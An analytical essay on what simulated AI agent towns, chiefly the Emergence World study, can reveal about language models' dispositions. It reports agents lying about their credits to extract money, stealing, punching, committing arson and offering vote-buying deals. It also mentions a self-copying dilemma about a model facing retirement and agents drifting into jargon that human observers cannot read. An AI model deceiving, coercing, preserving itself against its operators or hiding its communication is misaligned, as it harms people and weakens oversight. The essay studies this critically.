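# What collective outcomes in AI agent societies reveal about a model's dispositions

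## Agent societies, outcomes and dispositions

An agent society is a group of AI agents that interact in a shared simulated environment over many steps. Researchers have built such societies in the form of towns, markets and social networks, and recorded whether the group cooperated, passed laws, turned violent or died out. Some researchers want a stand-in for human society. Others want to learn about the language models that drive the agents, so they run the same town on different models and compare the outcomes. If one town stays peaceful and another turns violent, the difference may reflect different dispositions in the two models, but that inference depends on how much of the outcome comes from the model and on what it means for a model to have a disposition.

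### From a model to an agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and no loop, so it responds to one prompt and then stops, according to Hugging Face's glossary for developers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). To make it act, developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions read before anything else), the memory, the tools, and the control loop that calls the model repeatedly. Many developers call all or part of the scaffold a "harness". An agent is the model together with its scaffold.

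*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes how each turn works in a simulated town of ten agents. The scaffold starts the turn by building a new system prompt from fixed text and current facts from a database. The prompt gives the time, the weather, where everyone is, and the agent's profession, relationships, stored memories and needs. Needs are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the prompt warns that the agent will die if its energy reaches zero. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured command such as going to the town hall, paying another agent or punching one. The software then checks whether the agent meets the conditions for that call. For instance, an agent that isn't at the town hall can't vote, even if it writes that it has. If the call goes through, the software changes the environment, for example by moving credits, burning a building or recording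 a vote. The result returns to the model, the event enters the agent's memory, and the model makes its next call, until it calls the tool that ends the turn. The scaffold discards any text the model writes outside a tool call.

So the model can read only what the scaffold shows it of the town and do only what the tools permit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, explains that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

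Even a small change to the setup around a model can affect its performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) kept the model the same but changed one instruction to a coding agent, encouraging it to stop and report when it had difficulty. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Rodionov acknowledges that some of the gain may come from extra computation.

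What a model says can also differ from what an agent built on it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares two versions of one dilemma. In the questionnaire version, a model reads in a few sentences that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then states whether it would. An agent at work in that company would have to piece together the same facts from emails, lunch chat and a file listing, and it would act by issuing commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open empirical question whether the model's answers predict the agent's actions, though they think assuming so is a strong assumption with little support. Their argument is a good reason to observe agents' actions directly, which agent societies give researchers many opportunities to do.

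### From agents to a society

The modern line of work began with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put twenty-five agents into a cartoon town named Smallville and gave one of them the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents spread the invitation without a script, and a group of them turned up together at the right time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers studying a team of agents in assigned roles ask how well the team solves its task, while those studying an open-ended environment like Smallville ask what overall structure arises from the agents' local interactions.

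A society needs more than agents, and Li and Tao (2026) formally define the other parts in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. At every step, a visibility mechanism determines what each agent can observe, and a scheduler determines which agents may act. The active agents choose their actions, every agent's memory updates, and the environment moves to its next state. Before the first step, someone has to decide which agents exist, which have ties to each other, and what each one knows. Li and Tao are writing about simulations of human societies, and they object that researchers treat these parts as engineering details even though they can dominate the result. The same objection applies when researchers are studying the model itself. For example, an agent that always moves first gets first pick of anything scarce, whichever model drives it.

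Here, a world is one complete run of an agent society, from its starting state to its end. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for the simulated environment, which is run many times. A collective outcome is a fact about what happened in a whole world, such as the number of survivors, crimes or laws passed. It can differ from what the agents reported. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

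### Dispositions, capabilities and values

Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Philosophers analyse dispositions this way, as a link between a stimulus condition and a characteristic manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats solubility as the easy case. Fragility is harder, because shattering and cracking count as manifestations of it, but it is unclear whether splintering does. Anyone who calls a model "aggressive" or "cooperative" faces the same difficulty and has to specify which acts count and under which conditions.

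Language models are also less regular than sugar, so the definition needs probabilities. A model's disposition is its pattern of conditional probabilities

P(action | situation)

over a stated range of situations. It records, for each situation in the range, how likely the model is to take the action there.

Psychologists came to a similar view of human personality after decades of trouble with a simpler one. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports observations from a children's summer camp, where researchers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded verbal aggression in five situations: when another child teased or provoked the child, when another child made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others after an adult's warning,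 but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and not unusually aggressive after a warning.

A visitor who heard each of these children shout once would have the same evidence about both, and it would tell the visitor very little, because a child who shouts in one such situation out of twenty and a child who shouts in nineteen can both be heard shouting once. Even if the visitor guessed correctly how often the children shout, the guess would leave out when they shout, which is how these two differ most. The researchers found this difference through long observation. They compared each child's profile across two separate sets of occasions and found a correlation of 0.89 for child 9 and 0.49 for child 28. If the variation within each profile had been noise, the average correlation over all the children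 would have been about zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression but only 0.19 for friendly and helpful talk, so a stable profile in one kind of behaviour doesn't guarantee a stable profile in another.

Observing an AI agent reveals the disposition of its whole configuration, not just of its model. In Li and Tao's definition, an agent draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on its observation, its memory and its "LLM configuration", which includes the model, the prompt template and the tools. To attribute a pattern of behavior to the model, one has to check that it persists across a range of scaffolds (such as different prompt templates and tools) as well as situations.

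A disposition differs from a capability, which is what a model can do if it tries. A model that knows how to explain the making of a bioweapon but reliably declines to has the capability without the disposition. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express this difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, where they call dispositions "propensities". In their model, the chance of success on a task always rises with capability, but it rises and then falls as a propensity increases. For example, a task may require some caution, so that too little or too much makes success less likely. To measure propensities, they wrote deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer would usually reflect a propensity rather than a lack of skill.

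Simulated towns are hard enough that outcomes may reflect agents' abilities as well as their dispositions. In *Emergence World*, an agent must earn credits and spend them to recharge its energy, or it dies. If a population starves, its agents may have been indifferent to their own survival or their neighbours', or they may have failed to work out how recharging works. The number of survivors is the same either way. A low crime count is also ambiguous, because agents that do little of anything commit few crimes.

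Attributing a value to an agent is a stronger claim than attributing a disposition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) counts a tendency as a value only if it shapes perception, planning and action across superficial changes of situation, persists when no approval is expected, and fits with the agent's other commitments. An agent that never steals while its prompt forbids theft has shown a disposition not to steal under that prohibition, but it may or may not value honesty. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes a compatible distinction between a model's latent "value core" and the values it expresses, which shift with the context and the course of its reasoning. Collective outcomes result from expressed behaviour, so on either account a claim about values needs more support than a claim about dispositions, and most of what follows concerns dispositions.

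### The outcome equation

All the ingredients of a world fit into one line:

Y = F(model, scaffold, roles, tools, environment, peers, seed)

Y is the collective outcome, and F is the simulation, run step by step to the end. Tools and role descriptions reach the model through the scaffold, but they have their own variables in the equation because an experimenter can change them separately.

| Argument | What it covers | Example from *Emergence World* |
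|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model that produces each decision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash |
| Scaffold | The prompt template, the memory and the control loop | A prompt rebuilt every turn; three kinds of memory |
| Roles | The job, character and aims that the prompt gives an agent | Risk researcher, conflict mediator |
| Tools | The actions open to an agent | More than 120, from voting to arson |
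| Environment | Places, rules, incentives, turn order and starting state | A town of some 40 locations where energy runs down |
| Peers | The other agents, with the models behind them | Nine fellow residents |
| Seed | Chance | Two runs of one town that differ in their details |

The setup is everything the experimenter fixes apart from the model. Anyone who runs or judges such a study has to determine when a difference in the outcome Y justifies a claim about the model alone.

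There is a good case that collective outcomes can reveal a model's dispositions. The model chooses all of the thousands of actions in the town, in situations that no questionnaire writer would have thought of, and the software records what the agents did as well as what they said. If two towns differ only in their model and have different outcomes, the model seems to be the only remaining explanation. Akkil and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own study, in which towns that began alike ended anywhere between stable self-government and extinction. They write that a high crime count under identical rules shows a propensity for coercion "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". This conflicts with their section on limitations, where they ask readers not to take the results as "causal claims about the underlying models".

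The equation shows why the more cautious statement has some merit. When all the agents in a town run on one model, swapping the model also changes every agent's peers, so two of the equation's arguments change together. The setup alone can also change Y in ways that are hard to predict. Liu and colleagues simulated a public-goods game, in which each agent decides how much to pay into a common pot, and added a sentence expressing a dislike of inequality to the agents' profiles. Different wordings of that idea could push the outcome in opposite directions. They also point out that different individual rules can produce the same group pattern, which is one reason a group can mislead an observer about its members.

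A confound is something other than the model's dispositions that could produce the same difference in outcome. For example, Akkil and colleagues left the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next word, at each vendor's default. If those defaults differ, the towns differed in temperature as well as in model. A seed is strictly the number that starts a random process, but here it means all chance variation between runs of the same setup.

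An ablation removes or neutralises one part of the setup to see what changes. Park and colleagues ran ablations in Smallville by cutting off agents' access to memory, reflection and planning, and found that the agents' behaviour became less believable.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Rodionov found a clear interaction between practice and model when the coding agent worked through seven practice mazes before the maze that counted. At the same effort setting, practice lowered the scores of agents running on GPT-5.5 and raised the scores of those running on GPT-5.6-sol. If model and setup also interact in agent societies, the model that produces the more peaceful town under one set of rules may produce the more violent one under another.

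## The Emergence World study: design, counts and results

Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, published the results of five simulated worlds in May 2026. Four ran on one model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed them, with three agents on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. All five worlds had the same ten characters, map and catalogue of more than 120 tools, and Akkil and colleagues planned to run each for 15 days of real time. They ran every configuration several times but report figures from one run of each, which they regard as representative.

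### How agents lived and died

Each agent started with three credits, which it could spend on energy only at home. At regular intervals, the agents could pitch their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch and vote on who deserved a grant. They could also give each other credits or steal them. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

The agents had a town hall and a five-article constitution. A proposal passed once 70% of all agents supported it. The proposer automatically counted as a supporter, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six more votes. A separate language model, working as an invisible administrator, then carried out the decision by amending the constitution, registering a new tool or removing an agent.

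Agents could punch, intimidate and steal from each other, and set fire to buildings. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but nobody enforced them. The study was partly about whether agents would follow shared rules without enforcement. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) later rebuilt the town from material Emergence AI had released. They note in *Guardrails Between Agents* that an agent could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect.

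The choice of models also limits the study's conclusions. Running ten agents for two weeks takes many model calls, so Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions, and they warn that the vendors' flagship models may behave differently. The Grok model was a "non-reasoning" variant, which answers without first working through the problem at length. The results are therefore about four particular products from early 2026, and names like "Grok" and "Claude" below refer only to those products.

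### What happened in the five worlds

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes (launch post) | Votes on proposals | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332, on 58 proposals | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number | 55–85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most of the five | Near 55% | 15 |
| Grok | 0, within 4 days | 183 | Few | High | 0 |
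| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | – | 0 |

The crime totals come from Akkil and colleagues' post announcing the study, and the rest comes mostly from their paper. The two sometimes differ. In the post, the Claude world has the highest civic participation, and the Grok and mixed worlds both have approval rates between 55% and 85%, which the team considers healthy. In the paper, the mixed world has the highest participation and an approval rate close to gridlock, while the few proposals in the Grok world have high approval.

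The Claude world's 98% may also overstate how united the town was. Its agents cast 5.7 votes per proposal, about as many as a proposal needed to pass. If voting closed at that point, any agents who would have objected later never got to vote. Akkil and colleagues call the pattern a rubber stamp.

The number of laws depends on the definition. *Research simulation*, a German news article from heise, reports two laws in the GPT-5-mini world and many in the Grok world. The paper records no new constitutional articles in either. A proposal can pass without changing the constitution, which may explain the laws in the Grok world. But the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so their two "laws" were probably proposals.

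The Emergence World study scores each world on eleven indicators, and the ranking of the worlds changes from one indicator to the next. In the mixed world, where seven agents died, the agents explored every building and published the most, with 360 blog and billboard posts. The Gemini agents, despite their crimes, declared the most relationships, covering 43 of the 90 possible directed pairs. The Claude agents wrote the most law but used only 5 of the 20 available relationship types. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds did badly on nearly everything, partly because most of these measures accumulate over time and those worlds lasted only four and seven days, respectively.

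### Crimes per world, per day and per action

The Gemini world had by far the most crimes, with 683 over 15 days, compared with 183 over about four days in the Grok world. Both totals come to about 46 crimes a day. Because Grok agents were dying off during those four days, their rate per living agent was probably somewhat higher.

Akkil and colleagues also divide violations by the number of actions agents took. This gives 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok, so Gemini is again slightly higher.

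The Grok and Gemini worlds compare differently over the same dates than over their whole runs. The team had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds, and published a running total of flagged violations by date. After two dates, the classifier had flagged 144 actions in the Grok world and 29 in the Gemini world. After six, when the Grok entries stop, the totals were 414 and 195. The Gemini world's rate then rose from about 33 flags per date over the first six dates to about 75 over the remaining eleven. Its whole-run average therefore includes a later period with many more flags, which no Grok agent lived long enough to reach.

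| Measure | Gemini world | Grok world |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes | 683 | 183 |
| Crimes per day | 46 | 46 |
| Violations per action | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Classifier flags after two dates | 29 | 144 |
| Classifier flags after six dates | 195 | 414 |

The classifier's counts exaggerate the difference, though. It flagged failed attempts and mentions of crimes as well as actual crimes, with about 2.3 flags per crime in the Grok world and 1.5 in the Gemini world. If those ratios held throughout, the Gemini world had about 130 crimes over its first six dates and the Grok world had 183, which is a much smaller lead for Grok than in the classifier's counts. The paper also describes the growth of crime in the Gemini world as near-linear, and perfectly linear growth would put that world at about 180 crimes after four days, level with Grok. The dates are a little uncertain too, since the table has six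 dates for a world that lasted about four days. A recount of the tool logs by hour would show how large Grok's early lead was.

Which measure to use depends on the question. The total shows how much damage a town suffered. For comparing models, figures from matching dates are fairer than whole-run averages, which can compare a young town with an old one. The crime rate per action comes closest to measuring a disposition, but its denominator includes actions like reading a billboard or writing a diary. Agents that do more of these will have a lower rate even if they respond to every provocation in the same way.

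### Three crime totals for the mixed world

The paper reports 237 explicit violations for the mixed world. The launch post and the press report 352 crimes, and the classifier's total is 600.

The 600 is the easiest to explain, because the classifier counted every action that looked like a violation of any kind, including lies, failed attempts and later references to a crime. A theft of credits could count twice if the agent then recorded it in its memory. The 237 is the sum of a table of violations by agent, which according to its caption covers only calls to the tools for punching, stealing and arson.

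The team's publications don't explain the difference of 115 between the counts of 237 and 352 crimes. The most likely reason is intimidation, which Akkil and colleagues include in the crime indicator in the project's public repository, although their paper defines the indicator as punches, thefts and arson. Including intimidation could raise the count substantially, because it made up almost all crime in the first study that Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran in their rebuilt town.

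This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the 237 includes at least one act of intimidation. The agent Kade has three violations in the table, which the paper's narrative describes as one threat and two thefts. Another agent, Flora, has 28 arsons in the table but 56 in the narrative. Using the higher number would raise the total to 265, still leaving 87 crimes unexplained. Anyone quoting a crime total for the mixed world should state which definition it uses, and anyone who needs an exact figure should recount from the logs.

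Crimes in the mixed world rose steeply until 8 April and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents may have developed some restraint. In their launch post, however, they report that crimes levelled off at the time seven of the ten agents died. Three agents would normally commit fewer crimes than ten, so the curve is evidence of restraint only if the crime rate per survivor also fell.

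### Lies in the peaceful world

The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they told the most verified lies, nearly all about money. An agent would tell its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits.

Akkil and colleagues looked for lies by checking each action that the classifier had flagged as deception against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

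| World | Deception flags | Verified lies | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check upheld fewer than half of the flags in the mixed world. Some of the false alarms were accurate accusations of theft or arson by one agent against another, which the classifier had flagged as fabrications even though the logs confirmed them. Others were offers to buy votes, which are questionable but aren't lies. The nine flags that nobody could check were mostly for boasts and stories, such as an agent's claim to have rewritten the ledger, which no tool allowed.

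In the Claude world, 11 of the 29 flags came from two experiments that the agents set up themselves. The agents deliberately spread false claims to see whether the others would notice, and they announced the exercise as a test. Akkil and colleagues excluded these flags from the count of lies because whether a declared experiment counts as deception depends on how deception is defined.

The number of flags also overstates the number of separate incidents. The classifier judged each action separately, so an agent that made the same false plea to five neighbours received five flags. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 Claude flags belong to about six episodes. If the two experiments are two of those six, the 18 verified lies come from about four. Akkil and colleagues don't give episode counts for the other worlds, so it isn't yet known which world had the most separate deceptions.

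The lie counts also need adjusting for how long each world ran. The Claude world's 18 lies in 15 days come to 1.2 a day, and the Grok world's four in about four days come to about one a day. These rates are close, and with numbers this small the order could easily change in another run. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude world until 7 April, the tenth date in its table. If the study had stopped after a week, it would have reported no crime and no detected deception there.

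The audit checked only actions the classifier had flagged, so it couldn't find lies the classifier had missed. The classifier received only the first 300 characters of each action's details and judged actions in batches of 50. A few batches failed, and their actions counted as clean by default. The classifier also belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it more lenient there.

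The Emergence World study found a similar gap between talk and action in corruption. Agents in the Grok world offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, only two vote-buying deals went through, one of which ended in a refund, and no bribe was completed. How corrupt the Grok world looks therefore depends on whether a researcher counts offers or completed deals.

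### Did the agents die of violence or neglect?

No agents survived in the Grok world, but they appear to have died from running out of energy rather than from crime, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who examined the released logs. As Euronews (2026) reported at the time, the rules allowed agents to die only by running out of energy or losing a removal vote. The extreme violence in that world makes it easy to assume that the agents killed each other, and IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* mentions a viral video claiming that Grok "killed everyone".

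Crime could still have contributed to the deaths. A thief took all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and a fire closed a building for four hours, which could keep an agent from recharging at home. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that agents in the original worlds died while they still held credits. Theft can't explain those deaths, because the agents could afford to recharge and didn't.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the rebuilt town three times without any enforcement, for three simulated days each. All agents used a newer Grok model because xAI had retired the original. One run had 33 crimes and kept at least half of its population. The other two had four crimes between them, and in both, most of the agents died. These runs show that a town of Grok agents can lose most of its population with hardly any violence, but three runs are too few to show that violence protects a town. The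 rebuilt town also differs from the original in other ways, including energy that drains five times faster, so it can't establish what happened in the original Grok world.

The GPT-5-mini world is a clearer case of neglect. It had two crimes and no votes, and all ten agents died within seven days. Angelo (2026) wrote in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, a report for Fortune, that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, attributed the deaths to excessive rationality and a lack of survival instinct.

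Low activity would explain the data at least as well. Only 21% of the standard tools were used by three or more agents in this world, compared with 56% in the Grok world, which ran for even less time. The published crime rate is 0.4% of actions, and if that refers to the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions. The same calculation gives about 4,000 for the Grok world. Agents that did so little may never have learned how to earn credits and recharge, so neither their deaths nor their low crime count is strong evidence about their values.

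A researcher could check each agent's last day in the logs to find out which explanation is right. An agent that repeatedly tried to recharge and failed was trying to survive but lacked the skill. If an agent had credits, was at home and had used the recharge tool before, but still did something else, indifference to survival is more plausible, though the agent may also have lost track of its energy level.

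Akkil and colleagues label the outcome of the Grok world "collapse" and that of the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", although both ended with no survivors. Under their scoring guide, dysfunction requires an intact population, which the GPT-5-mini world didn't have. Collapse requires that fewer than half of the agents remain, which fits the GPT-5-mini world and also the mixed world, which had three survivors. The team chose the best-fitting label for each world by hand, and their choices seem to reflect how violent each world was as well as how it ended. The separate figures for survival, crime and voting are a better basis for comparing outcomes than the labels.

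### What Akkil and colleagues conclude

Akkil and colleagues attribute high crime counts to the model in one place and say in another that they make no causal claims about models. In their discussion, they take a third position, arguing that safety researchers should analyse the whole deployed system (the agents, their environment and the feedback between them) instead of the model in isolation.

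This is hard to reconcile with attributing crime to the model, and the study's data also favour looking at the whole system. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. If the propensity to crime belonged to the model alone, the rate shouldn't have fallen to about a tenth when the neighbours changed. There is also some evidence for attributing crime to the model. The Claude and Gemini worlds began from the same state under the same rules, yet the Claude world had no crimes and the Gemini world had hundreds. The choice of model probably made a large difference in this town, but it might not make the same difference in another town or among other agents, and the limitations section rightly doesn't claim that it would.

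### How the press and the OECD read the results

Emergence AI's own list of press reports, *Emergence coverage*, has 47 pieces about the study, including one from VICE with a headline about a chatbot that "Destroyed Everything in Just 4 Days". Most of the reports compare the models as if each had governed a country. Angelo's headline called Claude "the safest", but the article didn't mention the verified lies or that each result came from a single run.

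Huxiu calculated that the Grok world had 46 crimes a day and the Gemini world more than 45. Despite these similar rates, the article describes Grok as a rule-breaker that destroyed its society and Gemini's town as chaotic but lively, and concludes that each model has its own built-in tendencies. The descriptions apparently differ because Gemini's population survived and Grok's didn't.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public database of harm involving AI. Its entry *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) describes both Claude and Gemini as having "maintained order". That is true of Gemini only if order means that nobody died, because its world had more crimes than any other. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, instead reported that society broke down in every world but one. The OECD entry also classifies the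 simulation as an actual incident and lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", although only simulated characters died. Someone counting entries in the database would therefore count this one as a death. An AI system generated the entry's text, and a notice on the page warns readers not to treat the information as the OECD's official view.

Some reports offered explanations that the logs don't support. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers said the models committed crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. But in the Grok world, the first punches came within hours of the start. In November, *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) still attributed the outcomes to the models. Its summary also describes the towns as closed environments, although the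 agents had live news and internet access.

### Later runs with newer models

Emergence AI published a second study, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. It lasted 16 days and added shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes seven identical worlds run on different models. In one scenario, agents accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" a fellow agent.

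*Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), a post on the small Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports eight worlds and names DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among the models. Much of the second study concerned language. Over time the agents compressed their messages into private jargon, and up to about 55% of the messages in the Gemini world were unintelligible to human observers, compared with less than 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world again ended early, before the halfway point.

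That makes two Emergence AI studies in which a Grok world ended far ahead of schedule. For the second season, the company had planned to replace the first season's non-reasoning model with a reasoning version, Grok 4.2. If it did, the early ending happened with more than one version of Grok, which strengthens the case that something about Grok models makes them fare badly in this town. But Emergence AI ran both studies on the same platform, so the weakness may show up only under that platform's rules for energy and credits. The rebuilt town doesn't rule this out, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues copied most of the original prompts and adjusted their town until its Grok agents behaved like the original ones. They also ran it only on Grok, so it can't show whether another model would have done better.

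## What a group outcome can imply about its members

"Grok fails in simulated towns" could mean that one town died out, that towns of Grok agents usually die out under Emergence AI's rules, that Grok agents neglect their needs in many kinds of environment, or that they place little value on survival. The two early endings establish the first claim and give some support to the second, but do not settle the third or fourth. Researchers should decide which claim they want to make before running a study, because each one requires much more evidence than the last.

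### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Example | Additional evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| This world went this way | All ten Grok agents died within four days | Complete logs and a definition of the outcome |
| This setup with this model tends to go this way | Towns of Grok agents usually die out early under these rules | Repeat runs of the same setup |
| This model tends to act this way across setups | Grok agents neglect slow-moving needs in towns, offices and games | Runs with other rules, roles, tools and peers, and a look at single decisions |
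| This model has this value | Grok agents place little value on survival | Signs that the tendency shapes planning, fits the model's other commitments and isn't a lack of skill |

Writing the claim down before seeing the results also limits the temptation to fit it to them. Emergence World has eleven indicators, so a researcher who has already seen the scores can find support for almost any description of a model. A useful claim specifies the action that counts, the range of situations and the result that would refute it. For example, it's much easier to say what would refute "Grok agents with enough credits to recharge will run out of energy more often than Gemini agents, in three towns with different rules" than what would refute "Grok is self-destructive".

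In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies that used agents to simulate human societies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the agents' behaviour varied. They recommend that researchers claim only broad, group-level patterns when agents vary too little.

The step from the second claim to the third is the hardest because the subject changes from a group to a single agent's decisions. Social scientists studied how the two are related long before language models existed, and some of their best-known results show that inferring individual decisions from group outcomes can be misleading.

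### Two nearly identical crowds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

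Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but no one joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

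The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The result depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, so the average alone can't predict it.

Evenly spaced thresholds are contrived, and Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. The riot reaches about six people at most until the standard deviation passes about 12.2, when it jumps to nearly 100. Two models whose agents are equally ready, on average, to join in a crime could therefore produce a quiet town and a violent one, because one model's agents differ more from each other.

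Spread matters particularly for language models, which Wu and colleagues argue tend to act as an "average persona", with less variety than a human population. In the extreme case, all ten agents in a town would have a threshold of 1. Each would steal as soon as it saw one theft, but none would steal first, so the town would look the same as one whose agents would never steal.

Chance can have as large an effect as the thresholds. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random from a big city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0, and a 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds therefore produce no rioters or just one, even though they come from the same population as crowds that riot on a large scale.

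Friendships can also change the outcome. If friends count double, a person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 will join when 15 of their 20 friends are rioting, because the weighted share is 63 out of 120. In Granovetter's simulations, adding friendships usually reduced the riot of 100 to a single rioter. But the altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter without friendships, rarely went beyond five or ten with them. Inferring members' dispositions from a group outcome is therefore riskiest near a tipping point. A single run can't show whether a tipping point is near, but repeat runs that end at opposite extremes would strongly suggest that one is.

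### Sharp separation from mild preferences

A group outcome can also be more extreme than what its members want. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) put 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line in random order to represent two kinds of people. Each wanted at least four of its eight nearest neighbours to be of its own kind. At the start, 26 were dissatisfied, and they moved in turn to the nearest place that met their demand. After two rounds, everyone was content and the line consisted of six blocks, each made up of only one kind. Counting themselves, the members had wanted a ratio of at least five of their own kind to four of the other, but the final ratio was more than five to one.

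Schelling then played the same game on a board of 13 by 16 squares. The ratio of like to unlike neighbours rose to four to one or more when members demanded that half of their neighbours be like themselves, but stayed below 1.5 to one when they demanded about a third. A sharply divided board is therefore decent evidence that members demanded more than a third, at least under these rules.

Separation is poor evidence of motive, however. In another run, members wanted three neighbours of their own kind and were indifferent to the other kind. They separated about as much as the members who demanded half. In both cases, nearly 40% ended up with no neighbours of the other kind, so an observer who saw only the finished board couldn't tell whether its members disliked the other kind or just wanted some neighbours of their own. Similarly, if the agents in a simulated town split into factions, hostility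 is only one possible explanation.

### Efficient markets without intelligent traders

Some collective outcomes don't require the members to pursue any goal. In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. When people trade in laboratory versions of these markets, prices quickly approach the level that economic theory predicts, and economists had generally credited this to each trader's pursuit of profit. In 1993, Gode and Sunder reported an experiment in which they replaced the people with programs that did not seek profit.

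In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the programs' whole strategy took one line of code. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Their only constraint was that they couldn't propose a price at which they would lose money.

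A market of twelve such programs captured around 99% of the possible gains from trade, a share economists call allocative efficiency. A market of twelve human traders, mostly business students, captured virtually the same share. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for the error. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

They also ran programs that were free to make losing trades. Prices in those markets didn't converge, and efficiency was about 90% at most, according to Ladley's (2012) review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. The ban on losing trades therefore accounted for much of the difference between the purely random programs and the human traders. An observer who knew only that a market was 99% efficient would have no grounds for calling its traders intelligent.

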